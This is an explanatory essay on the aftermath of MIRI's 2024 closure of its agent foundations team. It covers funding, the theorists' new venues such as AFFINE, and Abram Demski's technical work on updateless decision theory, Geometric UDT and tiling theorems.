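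Other readers thought that the team would be better off elsewhere. One initially considered the closure a serious mistake and drafted an open letter against it, arguing that this research should be ready in case AI systems became able to help with it, but decided not to publish the letter after talking to the team. This reader now thought that an organization devoted to agent foundations could raise its own money, choose its own problems and control its own budget, which would be better than fitting into one that "was not hopeful about their work". The reader was already helping the researchers look for fiscal sponsorship, although they had not yet agreed on a leader or a common agenda. Someone else answered that they didn't need a common agenda, and that an umbrella organization for individual researchers would be a better start.

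There was also a political argument for separation. Advocacy and mathematics have little in common as daily work, and MIRI could take more controversial positions if it didn't have to consider the effect on its theorists. The theorists could apply to donors who disliked MIRI's politics. These advantages depended on the theorists finding funding, and the commenter who had asked about the pause also asked how Garrabrant and Demski would support themselves.

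Rob Bensinger, who worked in communications at MIRI, replied to the question about the pause, though his comments there represent his own views unless he says otherwise. He wrote that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and that he expected it to sponsor more, but its leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it. He considered the research a net benefit. MIRI's main aims were to make a halt more likely and to improve general understanding of the problem in case someone else had a better idea, but it was also open to alignment projects, including ones that would be useful only if a pause happened.

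Bensinger's answer resolves the apparent contradiction, because an institute can want a pause, believe that research should continue during it, and still judge this particular research a poor use of its own limited attention. The remaining disagreement is about how promising agent foundations was, and Bensinger reported the leaders' opinion on that without giving an argument for it.

Duncan Sabien, another MIRI employee, judged the team more favourably when a reader of MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal asked which of the institute's past projects had succeeded. Speaking only for himself, Sabien called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time". He said it had produced a great deal of good research and many ideas that had become basic to discussions of agency across the wider field of AI. He contrasted it with an ambitious research push involving many people, which he thought had been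 the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. He dated that push to 2020 and 2021. The programme that Soares had declared largely failed was earlier, so Sabien may have meant a different project.

Sabien gave no examples of the team's influence, and he was answering a potential donor on behalf of an institute that was asking for money. His comparison is also hard to check because, as he confirmed, MIRI did not publish full lists of its projects and their costs. Even so, he rated the work MIRI had dropped above the programme that had displaced it, although he was an employee who supported the new direction. His phrase "at the time" is compatible with the view Soares and Yudkowsky had reached by 2024, that such research had been worth doing but would now come too late.

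## Where the researchers and the money went, 2024 to 2026

MIRI was not short of money when it closed its agent foundations team. In a year-end update, it reported annual spending for 2019 to 2023 that ranged from $5.4 million in 2022 to $7.7 million in 2020. It expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and finish the year with $16 million in reserves, partly because its stocks and bonds had done well. Those reserves would last just over two years. MIRI had not run a fundraiser since 2019.

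MIRI was less sure about future income, because it didn't know whether donors who had paid for alignment research would also pay for advocacy. But it thought the new work might be easier to fund, since the argument for it is simpler and less technical. One reader complained that the update gave hardly any details of what MIRI had done that year. A member of the communications team agreed and said much of the year had gone into hiring, setting up new teams and moving to a larger office.

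### What MIRI does now

Lisa Thiergart founded the technical governance team in February 2024, according to MIRI's team page. The team studies how governments could halt the development of superintelligence and check that other countries had done the same. On the team, Aaron Scher works mainly on verification. Peter Barnett, who joined MIRI in 2022 to work on technical alignment, now studies how regulators could use tests of AI systems. David Abecassis, a former video game designer, works on competition between the United States and China. Thiergart, who probably wrote the dissenting footnote in the 2024 strategy, no longer led the team or appeared on MIRI's staff page by May 2026.

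The communications team had about seven full-time members at the end of 2025, including Yudkowsky and Soares. Its main project was their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published that September, in which they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. The governance team helped write a draft treaty to accompany the book, and later developed the treaty into a draft international agreement.

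MIRI (2025) reported that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, but thought it was too early to assess the book's effect with confidence. Producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned. In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*). In the autumn of 2026 MIRI was still publishing mainly for policymakers, including a memo on China and a piece by Scher that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf.

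MIRI also kept "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research", according to its 2025 account of its activities. Its middle estimate for 2026 spending was about $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. The research figure includes most of the governance team's work, so only part of it can go to mathematics.

### New donations

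MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and to have $10 million left at the end of the year. That December it tried to raise $6 million. About 350 people gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) added $1.6 million in matching money. SFF is a grant-making process whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The $3.4 million total was the most MIRI had ever raised in a fundraiser, but only 57% of the target.

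Returning donors provided 62% of the individual donations, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). This suggests that many of MIRI's old supporters accepted its change of course. The other 38% came from 195 new donors.

Two much larger gifts followed. An anonymous donor offered $2.9 million in January 2026, and soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. His gift was more than MIRI had spent in any year since 2019. Together with the fundraiser, the two gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

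### Eisenstat and Fallenstein

MIRI's break with its theorists was less complete than its announcement suggested. In the second half of 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended a $103,000 grant for Sam Eisenstat's research, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The money was to go through MIRI and Ashgro, an organization that receives grants on behalf of many small AI safety projects. A year later SFF recommended $593,000, divided equally between the same two organizations. In 2026 it recommended another $500,000, all through MIRI. In May 2026 MIRI's *Team* page listed 26 leaders and staff, including Eisenstat and one other longtime theorist.

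So either Eisenstat never fully left, or the connection resumed within months. The arrangement resembles the fiscal sponsorship that MIRI still provides for AI Impacts. MIRI had considered sponsoring the whole team that way but rejected the idea. Hosting one researcher may have seemed easier than hosting a group with no agreed leader or agenda.

The other theorist on the page was Benya Fallenstein, who wrote MIRI's first technical agenda with Soares and later helped start the engineering programme. Since Fallenstein had worked on both theory and engineering at MIRI, the listing doesn't necessarily mean that a member of the closed team had come back. No SFF grant from 2024 to 2026 lists Fallenstein, so MIRI probably pays for this work itself.

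### Garrabrant and Demski

Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski were not on the page. Garrabrant continued to publish, and a paper on causation that he co-wrote with Eisenstat appeared in December 2024. SFF's grants for these years don't name either of them, although either could have received money through a group that applied for several people.

In August 2024, when he had no grant, Demski opened an account on Patreon, where supporters pay creators directly. He didn't expect it to become his main income. In 2025 he had funding through Manifund, a website where donors choose among publicly posted proposals. His *Understanding Trust project update* describes how he used the money.

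That spring he led a project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, with four less experienced collaborators: Norman Hsia, Hanna Gabor, Paul Rapoport and Roman Malov. Hsia and Rapoport became co-authors of *Understanding Trust*, a paper he had drafted in 2024. Anyone could ask to join the weekly meetings, which a few other people attended, and they continued after the project ended. He recorded most of the meetings, hoping to publish videos explaining his research agenda, but admitted he was bad at this part of the work.

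This way of working was very different from MIRI's policy of private research by default, which Demski had found exhausting. It brought him two co-authors within a year, but it also left him dependent on short grants and responsible for teaching, publicity and reports to donors alongside his work on updateless agents.

### The Agent Foundations Field Network

The theorists' supporters had hoped that a new organization would replace the team, and the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) was an attempt at one. Someone involved in running AFFINE commented under MIRI's 2024 announcement that it had applied to SFF on behalf of several former MIRI members but had received fairly little. The commenter added that the field still had no institutional home and that researchers would probably have to keep applying for money separately.

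The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended two grants to AFFINE in 2025, $165,000 for technical research and $79,000 for a project on algorithm design. In 2026 it recommended a further $203,000 for technical research. The table compares these sums with the grants for Eisenstat and with MIRI's forecasts of its own spending. The grant figures come from SFF's published lists.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
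|---|---|---|---|
| SFF grants for Eisenstat's research | $103,000 | $593,000 | $500,000 |
| SFF grants to AFFINE | none | $244,000 | $203,000 |
| MIRI's total spending | $5.6 million | $7.1 million | $8 million |

In 2025 the grants for Eisenstat and AFFINE came to $837,000, about 12% of what MIRI expected to spend. AFFINE, the field's new network, received about 3% of MIRI's expected spending, and its grants over two years were less than MIRI spends in a month. These figures give only a rough idea of the scale, because they leave out Demski's money from Manifund and any private gifts, and some of AFFINE's money may have gone to people who never worked at MIRI.

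The funders also changed. In 2025 all $837,000 came from Tallinn. In 2026 Moskovitz provided $601,000 of the $703,000 for Eisenstat and AFFINE, and Tallinn gave the other $102,000. Without Moskovitz's money, the two would have received about 85% less from SFF in 2026. Moskovitz had just given MIRI more than sixteen times that $601,000.

SFF's method of choosing grants probably helps a field that few people believe in. In each round, about twelve evaluators estimate how much good additional money would do for each applicant, and a computer simulation turns their estimates into recommended sums. The method favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. In 2024, all $103,000 for Eisenstat came from a three-person panel specialising in freedom-related applications. Support was broader the next year. Of the total recommended, $251,000 came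 from the main panel of six, $195,000 from the freedom panel, and the remaining $147,000 from a calculated average of all the evaluators.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Bourgon and Soares, MIRI's chief executive and president, among the six members of the main panel. Their panel recommended more than five times as much for Eisenstat's research as for MIRI, whose $1.6 million came almost entirely from the freedom panel. SFF publishes each panel's totals but lets evaluators decide whether to reveal their own estimates, so the totals don't show whether MIRI's leaders argued for the work they had stopped funding, or whether the other four members did.

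### A month without papers

AFFINE held its first seminar in 2026, a month-long retreat in the Czech Republic with thirty participants. Most had a background in science or mathematics. In a retrospective, AFFINE's organizers argued that people still lack the concepts of mind, values and purpose needed to state the alignment problem properly. Funders and training programmes want visible results within months, which pushes newcomers towards smaller problems with established methods. The organizers therefore asked participants for no papers or experiments.

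At first the participants didn't believe this. They assumed the organizers secretly wanted some output and tried to work out what it was. The organizers solved this by telling them plainly that they were there for ambitious theory, not for anything they could make much progress on in a month. Because there are few good mentors, the organizers also built an app where participants listed the subjects they could explain, and the participants did most of the teaching themselves.

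Some participants wanted careers in policy or public communication. The organizers first saw this as a flaw in a theory seminar, but changed their minds when these participants said the seminar was much more useful than the policy events they had attended. The organizers now plan to invite such people deliberately. AFFINE's experience suggests that advocates can benefit from spending time with theorists, even if the two groups work in separate organizations, as they have since MIRI closed its team.

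The organizers gave another reason for this kind of training. They expected progress to depend increasingly on people who can find the right questions, because AI systems are improving fastest on problems with a clear way to check the answer, such as programming and technical mathematics. They quoted Demski, who had said that with one of Anthropic's 2026 models he felt he could "just keep going and keep making progress". His remark only partly fits their argument, because much of his own work is looking for the right concepts. If AI already speeds up that work, the line between the two kinds of research may be less sharp than the organizers assumed.

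On a scale of one to ten, participants rated their willingness to recommend the seminar at 9.1 and its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. They had chosen to attend, and they were rating their own progress soon after a month that many had loved. The organizers wrote that the numbers "don't matter". The seminar's value depends on whether any of the thirty participants produces a better formulation of the problem, which could take years to find out.

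Nineteen mentors took part, including Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, whose theory of infra-Bayesianism MIRI had promoted in 2020. Garrabrant, Eisenstat and Fallenstein were not among them. AFFINE began as a way to fund people already working on agent foundations, but by 2026 its most visible activity was introducing new people to the subject.

AFFINE's plans included a second seminar in January 2027, a longer fellowship and eventually a hub that would support several research organizations. Its founder, Mateusz Bagiński, and two colleagues asked for donations on Manifund to fund the preparations. They proposed to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months.

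### From decisions to concepts

Since 2024 the former team's new theories have mostly been about how concepts form, and less about how agents should decide or bargain. This work grows out of the problem of realistic world-models in MIRI's 2014 agenda. An agent smaller than its world has to describe that world with a limited number of useful concepts, and a theory of agents should explain which ones.

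Eisenstat's theory of condensation addresses this with an account of how to organize information so that it is easy to use. In *Condensation*, Demski explains it with an information desk where clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any question a visitor asks. The goal is to fetch as little text as possible. Suppose fluid mechanics and population dynamics each need 30 pages of their own and the same 20 pages on differential equations. If both notebooks contain those 20 pages, a clerk must fetch 100 pages for a visitor who asks about both subjects. If differential equations have a separate notebook with both tags, the clerk fetches only 80, and a visitor with one question still needs 50. Ordinary data compression minimizes only the length of the whole record, so it can produce an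 unreadable block that someone has to unpack completely before answering anything. Condensation instead favors putting shared ideas in one place. Eisenstat proved that if two people each organize the same material almost as efficiently as possible, their notebooks will be almost equivalent, so each can translate the other's concepts into their own.

The theorem could help explain when two very different minds would end up with the same concepts. How much it explains depends on how often such an efficient organization exists. In a perfect one, anything that several answers share must be recoverable from each answer alone. This is nearly true of points in a tight cluster, because any single point shows roughly where the centre is. It is far from true of tosses of a biased coin, because they all share the bias but one toss reveals very little about it. The theorem therefore gives a strong reason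 to expect agreement about some concepts and a weaker one for others.

Demski noted that condensation resembles the work of John Wentworth, an independent researcher who also studies which concepts different minds would share. He considered condensation the first real progress he had seen towards a general theory of data structures, the study of how to store information in computers. He was describing a colleague's work, but he gave a reason: most mathematics of information measures only how briefly one can record something, not how easily one can use it.

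*Factored space models* (2024), a paper by Garrabrant, Eisenstat and others, extends Garrabrant's earlier theory of finite factored sets to causation between levels of description. For example, the temperature of a gas depends entirely on the motion of its molecules.

Neither theory deals directly with commitment races or the choice of a fair agreement. If they succeed, they may help with decision theory indirectly, because an agent needs concepts to reason about its own policy or another agent's. Among the former team's members, Demski has most clearly continued to work on updatelessness.

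### Where the work is presented and taught

The theorists have no institute of their own, so they rely on venues they share with other researchers. One is ILIAD, a series of conferences on theoretical approaches to alignment, for which Demski wrote *Understanding Trust* in 2024. ILIAD's organizers also ran a residency with another group, Principles of Intelligence, and participants in the residency have since worked out how condensation relates to Wentworth's theory.

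Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, has become a financial host for much of this activity. In 2026 SFF sent it AFFINE's grants, as well as $20,000 for ILIAD's organizers (with up to $159,000 more in matching money) and $170,000 for a new publication, *The Alignment Journal*. This arrangement provides some of what people wanted from a new home for agent foundations, such as administration and a way to receive grants, but not the long-term salaries that MIRI paid a group of theorists for about a decade.

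Newcomers can also learn agent foundations through MATS, which pairs people entering AI safety with experienced mentors. According to *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a post by someone who works at MATS, about half of the technical research it supports is basic research, which includes agent foundations, interpretability and the testing of AI systems. MATS also trains people for many other careers. Scher and Abecassis both went through the programme before joining MIRI's governance team, and Thiergart mentored Abecassis.

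## Abram Demski's work on updateless agents, 2024 to 2026

Soto had warned that an updateless agent may get stuck with a bad prior. Abram Demski, who had worked with him on the problem, continued working on it after MIRI closed the agent foundations team. He looked for a way to let an updateless agent learn while keeping the advantages of ignoring some of what it knows. He also tried to prove that such an agent would have no reason to rewrite itself. By mid-2026 he had put this work aside to study when people can trust an AI system's judgement.

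### Possibilities the agent has not thought of

An agent cannot assign a sensible prior probability to something it has never thought of. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, worried about this because of commitment races, in which an AI system may rush to commit before it has thought of, say, other bargainers' ideas of fairness.

They distinguished two ways for an updateless agent to respond when a new possibility occurs to it. A closed-minded agent keeps following its plan. An open-minded agent writes a new prior that gives the possibility the probability the agent now thinks it should have had from the start, then follows whatever policy is best under that prior.

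Their example is a game of Chicken between a driver, Alice, and a predictor that foresees her whole policy and responds in its own interest. Alice gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she does and −10 if they crash. She commits to going straight, so the predictor swerves.

Suppose Alice has never considered that some predictors are "crazy" and hold firm whatever she does, until she sees a predictor hold firm. Let *p* be the probability she now thinks she should have given to a predictor being crazy. If she stays closed-minded and keeps her old policy, her expected payoff is −10*p*, because she crashes into every crazy predictor. If she is open-minded and swerves whenever the predictor holds firm, it is −1. Open-mindedness is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/10. At *p* = 1/2, for example, she averages −1 instead of −5.

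But an ordinary predictor can foresee this and hold firm on purpose, so that Alice starts to wonder whether it is crazy and swerves. She gets −1 against an opponent that would have swerved for a closed-minded driver. Macé and colleagues showed that an agent cannot always both avoid this exploitation and follow the best policy under its revised prior. They thought following the best policy mattered more, since an unexploitable Alice has to hold firm even against an opponent that will never swerve. They left open how an agent should choose its new prior, and when an open-minded agent would want to become permanently closed-minded, perhaps because other agents can simulate a closed-minded policy more easily.

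### A coin that has already landed

About six weeks after leaving MIRI, Demski took up the idea in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). He argued that a fixed prior can harm even an agent that has thought of every possibility.

In Demski's version of counterfactual mugging, Omega tells the agent that a coin has landed the wrong way and asks for $100. A week later Omega returns with the same request, based on the same flip, and explains that it will come every week forever. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for every week in which it predicted that the agent would pay.

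These are Nesov's original amounts, so by the prior each payment has an expected value of $4,950, no matter how many came before it. An agent following UDT therefore pays every week. Over fifty years it pays $260,000, although it has known since the first week that it will never receive the $26 million Omega would have given it had the coin landed the other way. Demski then asked readers to imagine that Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin, so that the payments benefit only a world in which mathematics is different.

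Several readers said they would happily pay. One thought the case was no different from a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Demski came to agree that the example persuades only people who already share his intuition. If the coin was fair, an agent that pays is keeping to a bargain it would have agreed to.

His other example better shows that the prior is more dangerous when it is wrong. An agent's prior gives it a 50% chance of living in Lizard World, where the lizards reward anyone whose policy is updateful. The agent actually lives on Earth, where Omega makes its usual offer once. With the amounts above, this prior values paying Omega at half of $4,950 and refusing at half of whatever the lizards offer. If they offer more than $4,950, the agent refuses to pay Omega even though it can see that it is on Earth, and no amount of evidence changes its answer. A reward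 of $5 billion is enough to make it refuse even if the prior gives Lizard World a one-in-a-million chance.

It is hard to keep such worlds out of a prior, because an agent that has to find out what kind of world it is in must start with a broad prior, which gives some probability to many strange worlds. Written decision problems avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent's prior matches the problem description. Demski argued that a real agent could only acquire such accurate beliefs by learning, which UDT does not do by default.

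A reader of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* replied that priors can mislead any agent. For example, someone might give up apples for life in case a hidden god rewards this after death. The reader thought a reasonable prior would give such gods little weight, and did not see why UDT needed anything more. Demski thought UDT was significantly worse off, because experience can at least rule out some of the worlds that an updateful agent worries about, whereas an agent following UDT still cares about Lizard World after learning that it does not live there.

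Another reader pointed out that just as many worlds may reward the opposite policy. Demski admitted that he had overstated his case. He still expected that in many situations, imaginary worlds would influence the actions of an agent with a broad prior more than its knowledge of its own world would.

### Updating late

Demski suggested a compromise he called Eventual Learning. At each time *t*, the agent applies UDT using the beliefs it had at some earlier time *f*(*t*). Because *f*(*t*) grows without limit, the agent eventually takes every fact into account.

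Suppose that in week *t* the agent uses its beliefs from week *t*/2, and it learns the result of Omega's flip in week 10. It pays from week 10 to week 19, a total of $1,000. From week 20 it refuses, because the beliefs it uses now include the result. But if Omega flips a new coin every week, the agent pays every time, because the beliefs it uses always date from before the latest flip. The agent also eventually stops caring about Lizard World.

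Demski did not fully endorse this rule, and he raised the main objection himself through an imaginary opponent. In week 10 the agent would like its later self to keep paying, so it has a reason to rewrite itself never to update on the flip. Demski answered that nobody had proved UDT free of this problem either. An agent with a broad and foolish prior might well rewrite itself out of ignorance.

His positive argument was that people do not know exactly what prior they would want an AI system to use. Suppose they have narrowed it down to two candidates, and acting on the wrong one, or on an even mixture, would be a catastrophe. If the system can work out which candidate is right, people would want it to do so and then drop the other. Demski thought the same applies to any agent that is still working out which prior to endorse.

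One commenter raised the trade-off from Soto's essay, since nobody can tell in advance which updates are safe. Demski proposed accepting Omega's offer only some of the time, to get part of the benefit without losing too much in any one branch. The commenter replied that each individual decision is still a choice between learning and holding to the plan. Demski saw no conflict between the two views, and there is little, because his proposal limits the loss in any one branch but doesn't remove the trade-off. A later reviewer agreed that no agent can be both perfectly updateless and able to learn, and preferred to be updateless about physical facts and to learn about logical ones. A reader had suggested a similar compromise to Soto.

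Demski gave a small calculation to show how an agent might pay only some of the time. In it, Omega comes five times, still using one coin, and the agent starts with $500. The calculation treats the coin's two outcomes as two people bargaining by Nash's rule, with a disagreement point of zero.

| Times the agent pays | Final wealth if the coin lands well | Final wealth if it lands badly | Product |
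|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Paying twice gives the largest product, whereas an agent following UDT would pay all five times. But the answer depends on the disagreement point. If the agent keeps its $500 when bargaining fails, any payment leaves the unlucky side worse off than no deal, so the agent never pays. Demski acknowledged this difficulty. The side that benefits has nothing to offer the side that pays, so he imagined the payments as part of a larger bargain.

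### Puppies and rainbows

In November 2025 Demski turned the bargaining idea into a specific proposal, *Geometric UDT*. His example is a superintelligent AI system that has to learn whether people value rainbows or puppies. The odds are even, and the system can tell which within three seconds of starting up. A world full of rainbows scores 100 if people value rainbows, but a world full of puppies scores only 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to produce.

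UDT works well if people care only about their own world. The average score is 95 for making whatever people turn out to value, compared with 50 for always making rainbows and 45 for always making puppies.

The result changes if people care just as much about the world they are not in. If they value puppies, they then also want puppies in the hypothetical world where people value rainbows. Alex Appel, who discovered this kind of hypothesis, called it a "nosy neighbor". The scores are now:

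| Policy | Score if people value rainbows | Score if people value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbows in both worlds | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Puppies in both worlds | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Each world gets what its people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Each world gets the opposite | 100 | 90 | 95 |

An agent following UDT makes rainbows in both worlds. If people in fact value puppies, it learns this within three seconds but still makes rainbows.

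It can make sense to care about a world that does not exist. For example, someone can care about patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that changes by fixed mathematical rules, whether or not any computer ever produces them. Someone might also care about another world because one of the two contains a detailed simulation of the other. Demski considered giving nosy hypotheses a probability of zero, but human values may well be nosy. A reader similarly pointed out that "nice neighbors", Demski's term for the alternative, would not mind if everyone around them were being tortured.

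His solution treats the two hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. The disagreement point is what an updateful agent would do, which here is to give each world what its people value, for scores of 100 and 90. The agent chooses the policy that maximizes the product of the gains over those scores. Making only rainbows would lower the puppy hypothesis's score by 90 from the disagreement point, so the agent cannot choose it.

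In this example there is nothing to trade, because making more rainbows means giving up puppies at the same rate in both worlds, so the agent behaves as if it had updated. The rule has more effect when the worlds differ. In the following invented example, rainbows score 100 in the rainbow world and 200 in the puppy world, while puppies score 90 in the rainbow world and 45 in the puppy world.

| Policy | Score if people value rainbows | Score if people value puppies | Average |
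|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbows in both worlds | 300 | 0 | 150 |
| Each world gets what its people value | 100 | 45 | 72.5 |
| Each world gets the opposite | 200 | 90 | 145 |

UDT again recommends rainbows everywhere, because 150 is more than 145. Geometric UDT has the agent swap, which doubles both scores compared with the updateful policy. The gains are 100 and 45, and no division of the two worlds gives gains with a larger product.

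Ordinary UDT would recommend the same swap to an agent that started out thinking rainbows were, say, 40% likely. Demski described this as replacing the agent's honest prior with a fair one. Because the honest prior still sets the disagreement point, no hypothesis does worse than it would under an agent that updates.

Whether the agent pays Omega in counterfactual mugging depends on what counts as a hypothesis. If each side of the coin is a separate hypothesis, paying scores worse than the updateful policy under the losing side's hypothesis, so the agent refuses. If both sides belong to one hypothesis about how the game works, paying raises that hypothesis's average score, so the agent pays. Demski suggested weighting each hypothesis by its probability, which makes the solution less sensitive to how someone divides up the prior.

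One reader thought UDT had been right. The reader reasoned that if neither kind of person cares which world the rainbows or puppies are in, the agent has no reason to find out which world it is in and should make whichever takes fewer resources. Demski agreed for cases where even odds best describe what people want. But he had in mind people who have definite values they cannot yet state, and for them a universe of rainbows may be an avoidable disaster.

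The reader answered that the average already accounted for the disaster. Demski then conceded that the usual case for letting an AI system adapt to people's values assumes that those values are not nosy. He instead claimed that people can know Geometric UDT is better by their true values, whatever those are. His own table doesn't support this, since people who value rainbows score 100 under Geometric UDT and 200 under UDT. Geometric UDT does guarantee that nobody does worse than under an updateful agent, which is a reason for people to prefer it if they care more about avoiding the worst case than about the average.

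Demski himself raised another problem, which arises when the agent also considers one hypothesis on which people love sunsets and another on which they hate them exactly as much. Anything that helps one of these harms the other, so under any acceptable policy both gains are zero. The product of all the gains is then zero too, even for a policy that doubles the scores for rainbows and puppies, so the rule gives no reason to choose that policy. An agent could avoid the problem for a single pair by leaving it out of the product. But if the set of hypotheses is so broad that every one has its opposite, any change that helps one hypothesis harms another, and no change is acceptable. Demski expected this to be common with machine-learning methods. He suggested requiring only that a "winning coalition" of hypotheses benefit, chosen so that it almost certainly includes what people really value, but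 he did not say how to choose it.

### Agents that leave themselves alone

While looking for a better version of UDT, Demski was also trying to prove that agents following the existing versions would stick with them. He knew of no such proof in August 2024, but he and his colleagues published several in March 2025.

They defined tiling in terms of trust between an agent making one decision and the same agent making a later one. The earlier agent could make certain changes to how the later one will decide, and it trusts the later one if it does not prefer to make any of them. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them always trusts its later self, where the possible changes include removing those properties. The definition also covers different agents. If the earlier agent is a person and the later one an AI system, the person trusts the system if they would have no reason to wish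 they had built it differently. If the roles are reversed, the system trusts people if it is content to let them make their own decisions, including a decision to shut it down.

Earlier work had dealt with agents that act only on what they can prove, and Löb's theorem was an obstacle to showing that such agents tile. Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities, but he did not show that any agent that reasons this way tiles.

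The proofs compare a policy that includes self-modification with one that only appears to include it. For example, one robot rewires itself with a soldering iron today so that it will press a green button tomorrow. Another robot only pretends to use the iron, then chooses to press green tomorrow. An observer could not tell the two apart. Demski and colleagues call the second robot's policy the effective policy of the first. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility.

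With that assumption, the proof for UDT 1.1, in which the agent compares whole policies, is very short:

1. Take any policy that includes self-modification.
2. Its effective policy produces the same behaviour without any.
3. By fairness, the two are worth the same.
4. So a self-modifying policy is never strictly better than every other policy, and the agent never strictly prefers one.

The proof for UDT 1.0 needs another assumption, because an agent that gets stuck on red in the earlier example of the two buttons would gain by rewiring itself to press green. Demski and colleagues exclude such cases. They assume that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each action in it also looks at least as good when the agent considers that action alone. The proof then goes:

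1. Suppose that at some point the agent strictly prefers an action that modifies itself.
2. By fairness, its effective policy is worth exactly as much as its actual policy.
3. By the new assumption, the action that the effective policy prescribes at this point looks at least as good as the self-modification.
4. That action does not modify the agent, which contradicts the first step.

Neither result satisfied Demski and colleagues. UDT 1.1 fixes every action in one enormous calculation, so the agent never has to trust a later decision it cannot foresee, but any realistic agent has to work out some of its actions when the time comes. The proof for UDT 1.0 allows for this, but it nearly assumes its conclusion, because the agent trusts itself only through what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good.

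They therefore gave another proof for UDT 1.0 in which the agent reasons about how it will decide. Here a self-modification can fix only one response to one future observation, and it cannot trigger further modifications. The argument is a chain of comparisons:

1. Rewiring itself today is worth the same as pretending to, given that it will take the forced action tomorrow anyway. This is a more detailed version of fairness.
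2. That is worth no more than the best pair of actions it could take today and tomorrow.
3. The best pair is worth no more than the best action today combined with "whatever action tomorrow belongs to the best pair". Demski and colleagues call this assumption Faith in Joint Argmax.
4. The action that belongs to the best pair is also the one UDT 1.0 will choose tomorrow on its own. This assumes that the two decisions need no special coordination.
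5. The agent already knows that it will do whatever UDT 1.0 recommends, so the condition about tomorrow adds nothing. Rewiring is worth no more than the best ordinary action today.

The agent needs to know what rule it will follow tomorrow, but not what it will do. However, step 3 makes the strong demand that the agent value its future choice at least as highly as if it already knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. Otherwise, if the agent thought that opening the left-hand door tomorrow would be worth $6, but expected only $5 from "whichever door I work out to be best", it would rewire itself to open the left-hand door.

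Fairness is also a stronger assumption than it looks. A reader of Demski's 2024 post had argued that UDT would not tile, because a decision to program an action in advance may correlate with different things from a later decision to take that action. People who program an AI system today probably reason like other people. If the system faces the same choice a thousand years later, with a computer the size of Jupiter, it probably reasons like other superintelligences. The two decisions could therefore have quite different effects on others whose choices depend on the same reasoning. Demski answered that every tiling result needs assumptions and that an agent's method of reaching a policy should not matter if the policy is the same. The reader agreed that this assumption would be enough for a proof, but doubted that it holds in practice. The 2025 theorems assume fairness, so they do not resolve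 that doubt.

### When thinking is a kind of evidence

All these proofs assume that the agent starts with a sensible prior. An agent that is also uncertain about mathematics does not, because a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues wanted such an agent to learn from its own later thinking unless it has a good reason not to, and they used another version of counterfactual mugging as a model for this.

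Omega now uses a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely, and shows the agent some practice flips before the real one. If the real flip lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the agent can win $100. In one version, Omega pays on tails only if the agent would have paid on heads *after seeing these same practice flips*. The agent should then estimate the bias from the practice flips and pay as long as the chance of heads is below 10/11. The chance is exactly 10/11 after nine heads in nine flips, so the agent should refuse after ten in ten.

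In another version, Omega considers everything the agent might have seen and pays with a probability equal to the total probability that the agent would have paid. The agent should then pay no matter how the practice flips land. The prior probability of ten heads in a row is 1/11, and that of eleven is 1/12. Paying after ten heads therefore costs the agent $10 × 1/12, or about 83 cents, on average. It also raises the probability that Omega pays $100 by 1/11 when the last flip is tails, which happens half the time, so it gains the agent about $4.55 on average.

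UDT 1.1 gets both versions right unchanged. The agent uses the evidence exactly when Omega does. The same behaviour is harder to get when the agent learns by thinking, because it is unclear what then counts as an observation. Demski and colleagues replace the observation with the agent's entire state of belief. But a logical inductor's beliefs are its prices, and a sentence describing all of them is far longer than any sentence it has yet priced. Sam Eisenstat found a way to price such long sentences so that each day's change of belief becomes an ordinary update on evidence. His conditions still allow some absurd prices, such as certainty that no price will change tomorrow. Demski and colleagues conjectured that a few more conditions would make a version of UDT 1.0 possible for such agents, and with it a more realistic tiling theorem, though they called the result they hoped for "still woefully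 unrealistic".

Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, dates from September 2025. In *Understanding Trust*, self-modifications are a special class of actions that always work and have known effects. The newer paper drops this distinction, and the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its later reasoning. This is more realistic, since a real machine might damage itself by accident. Demski considered it an incremental improvement.

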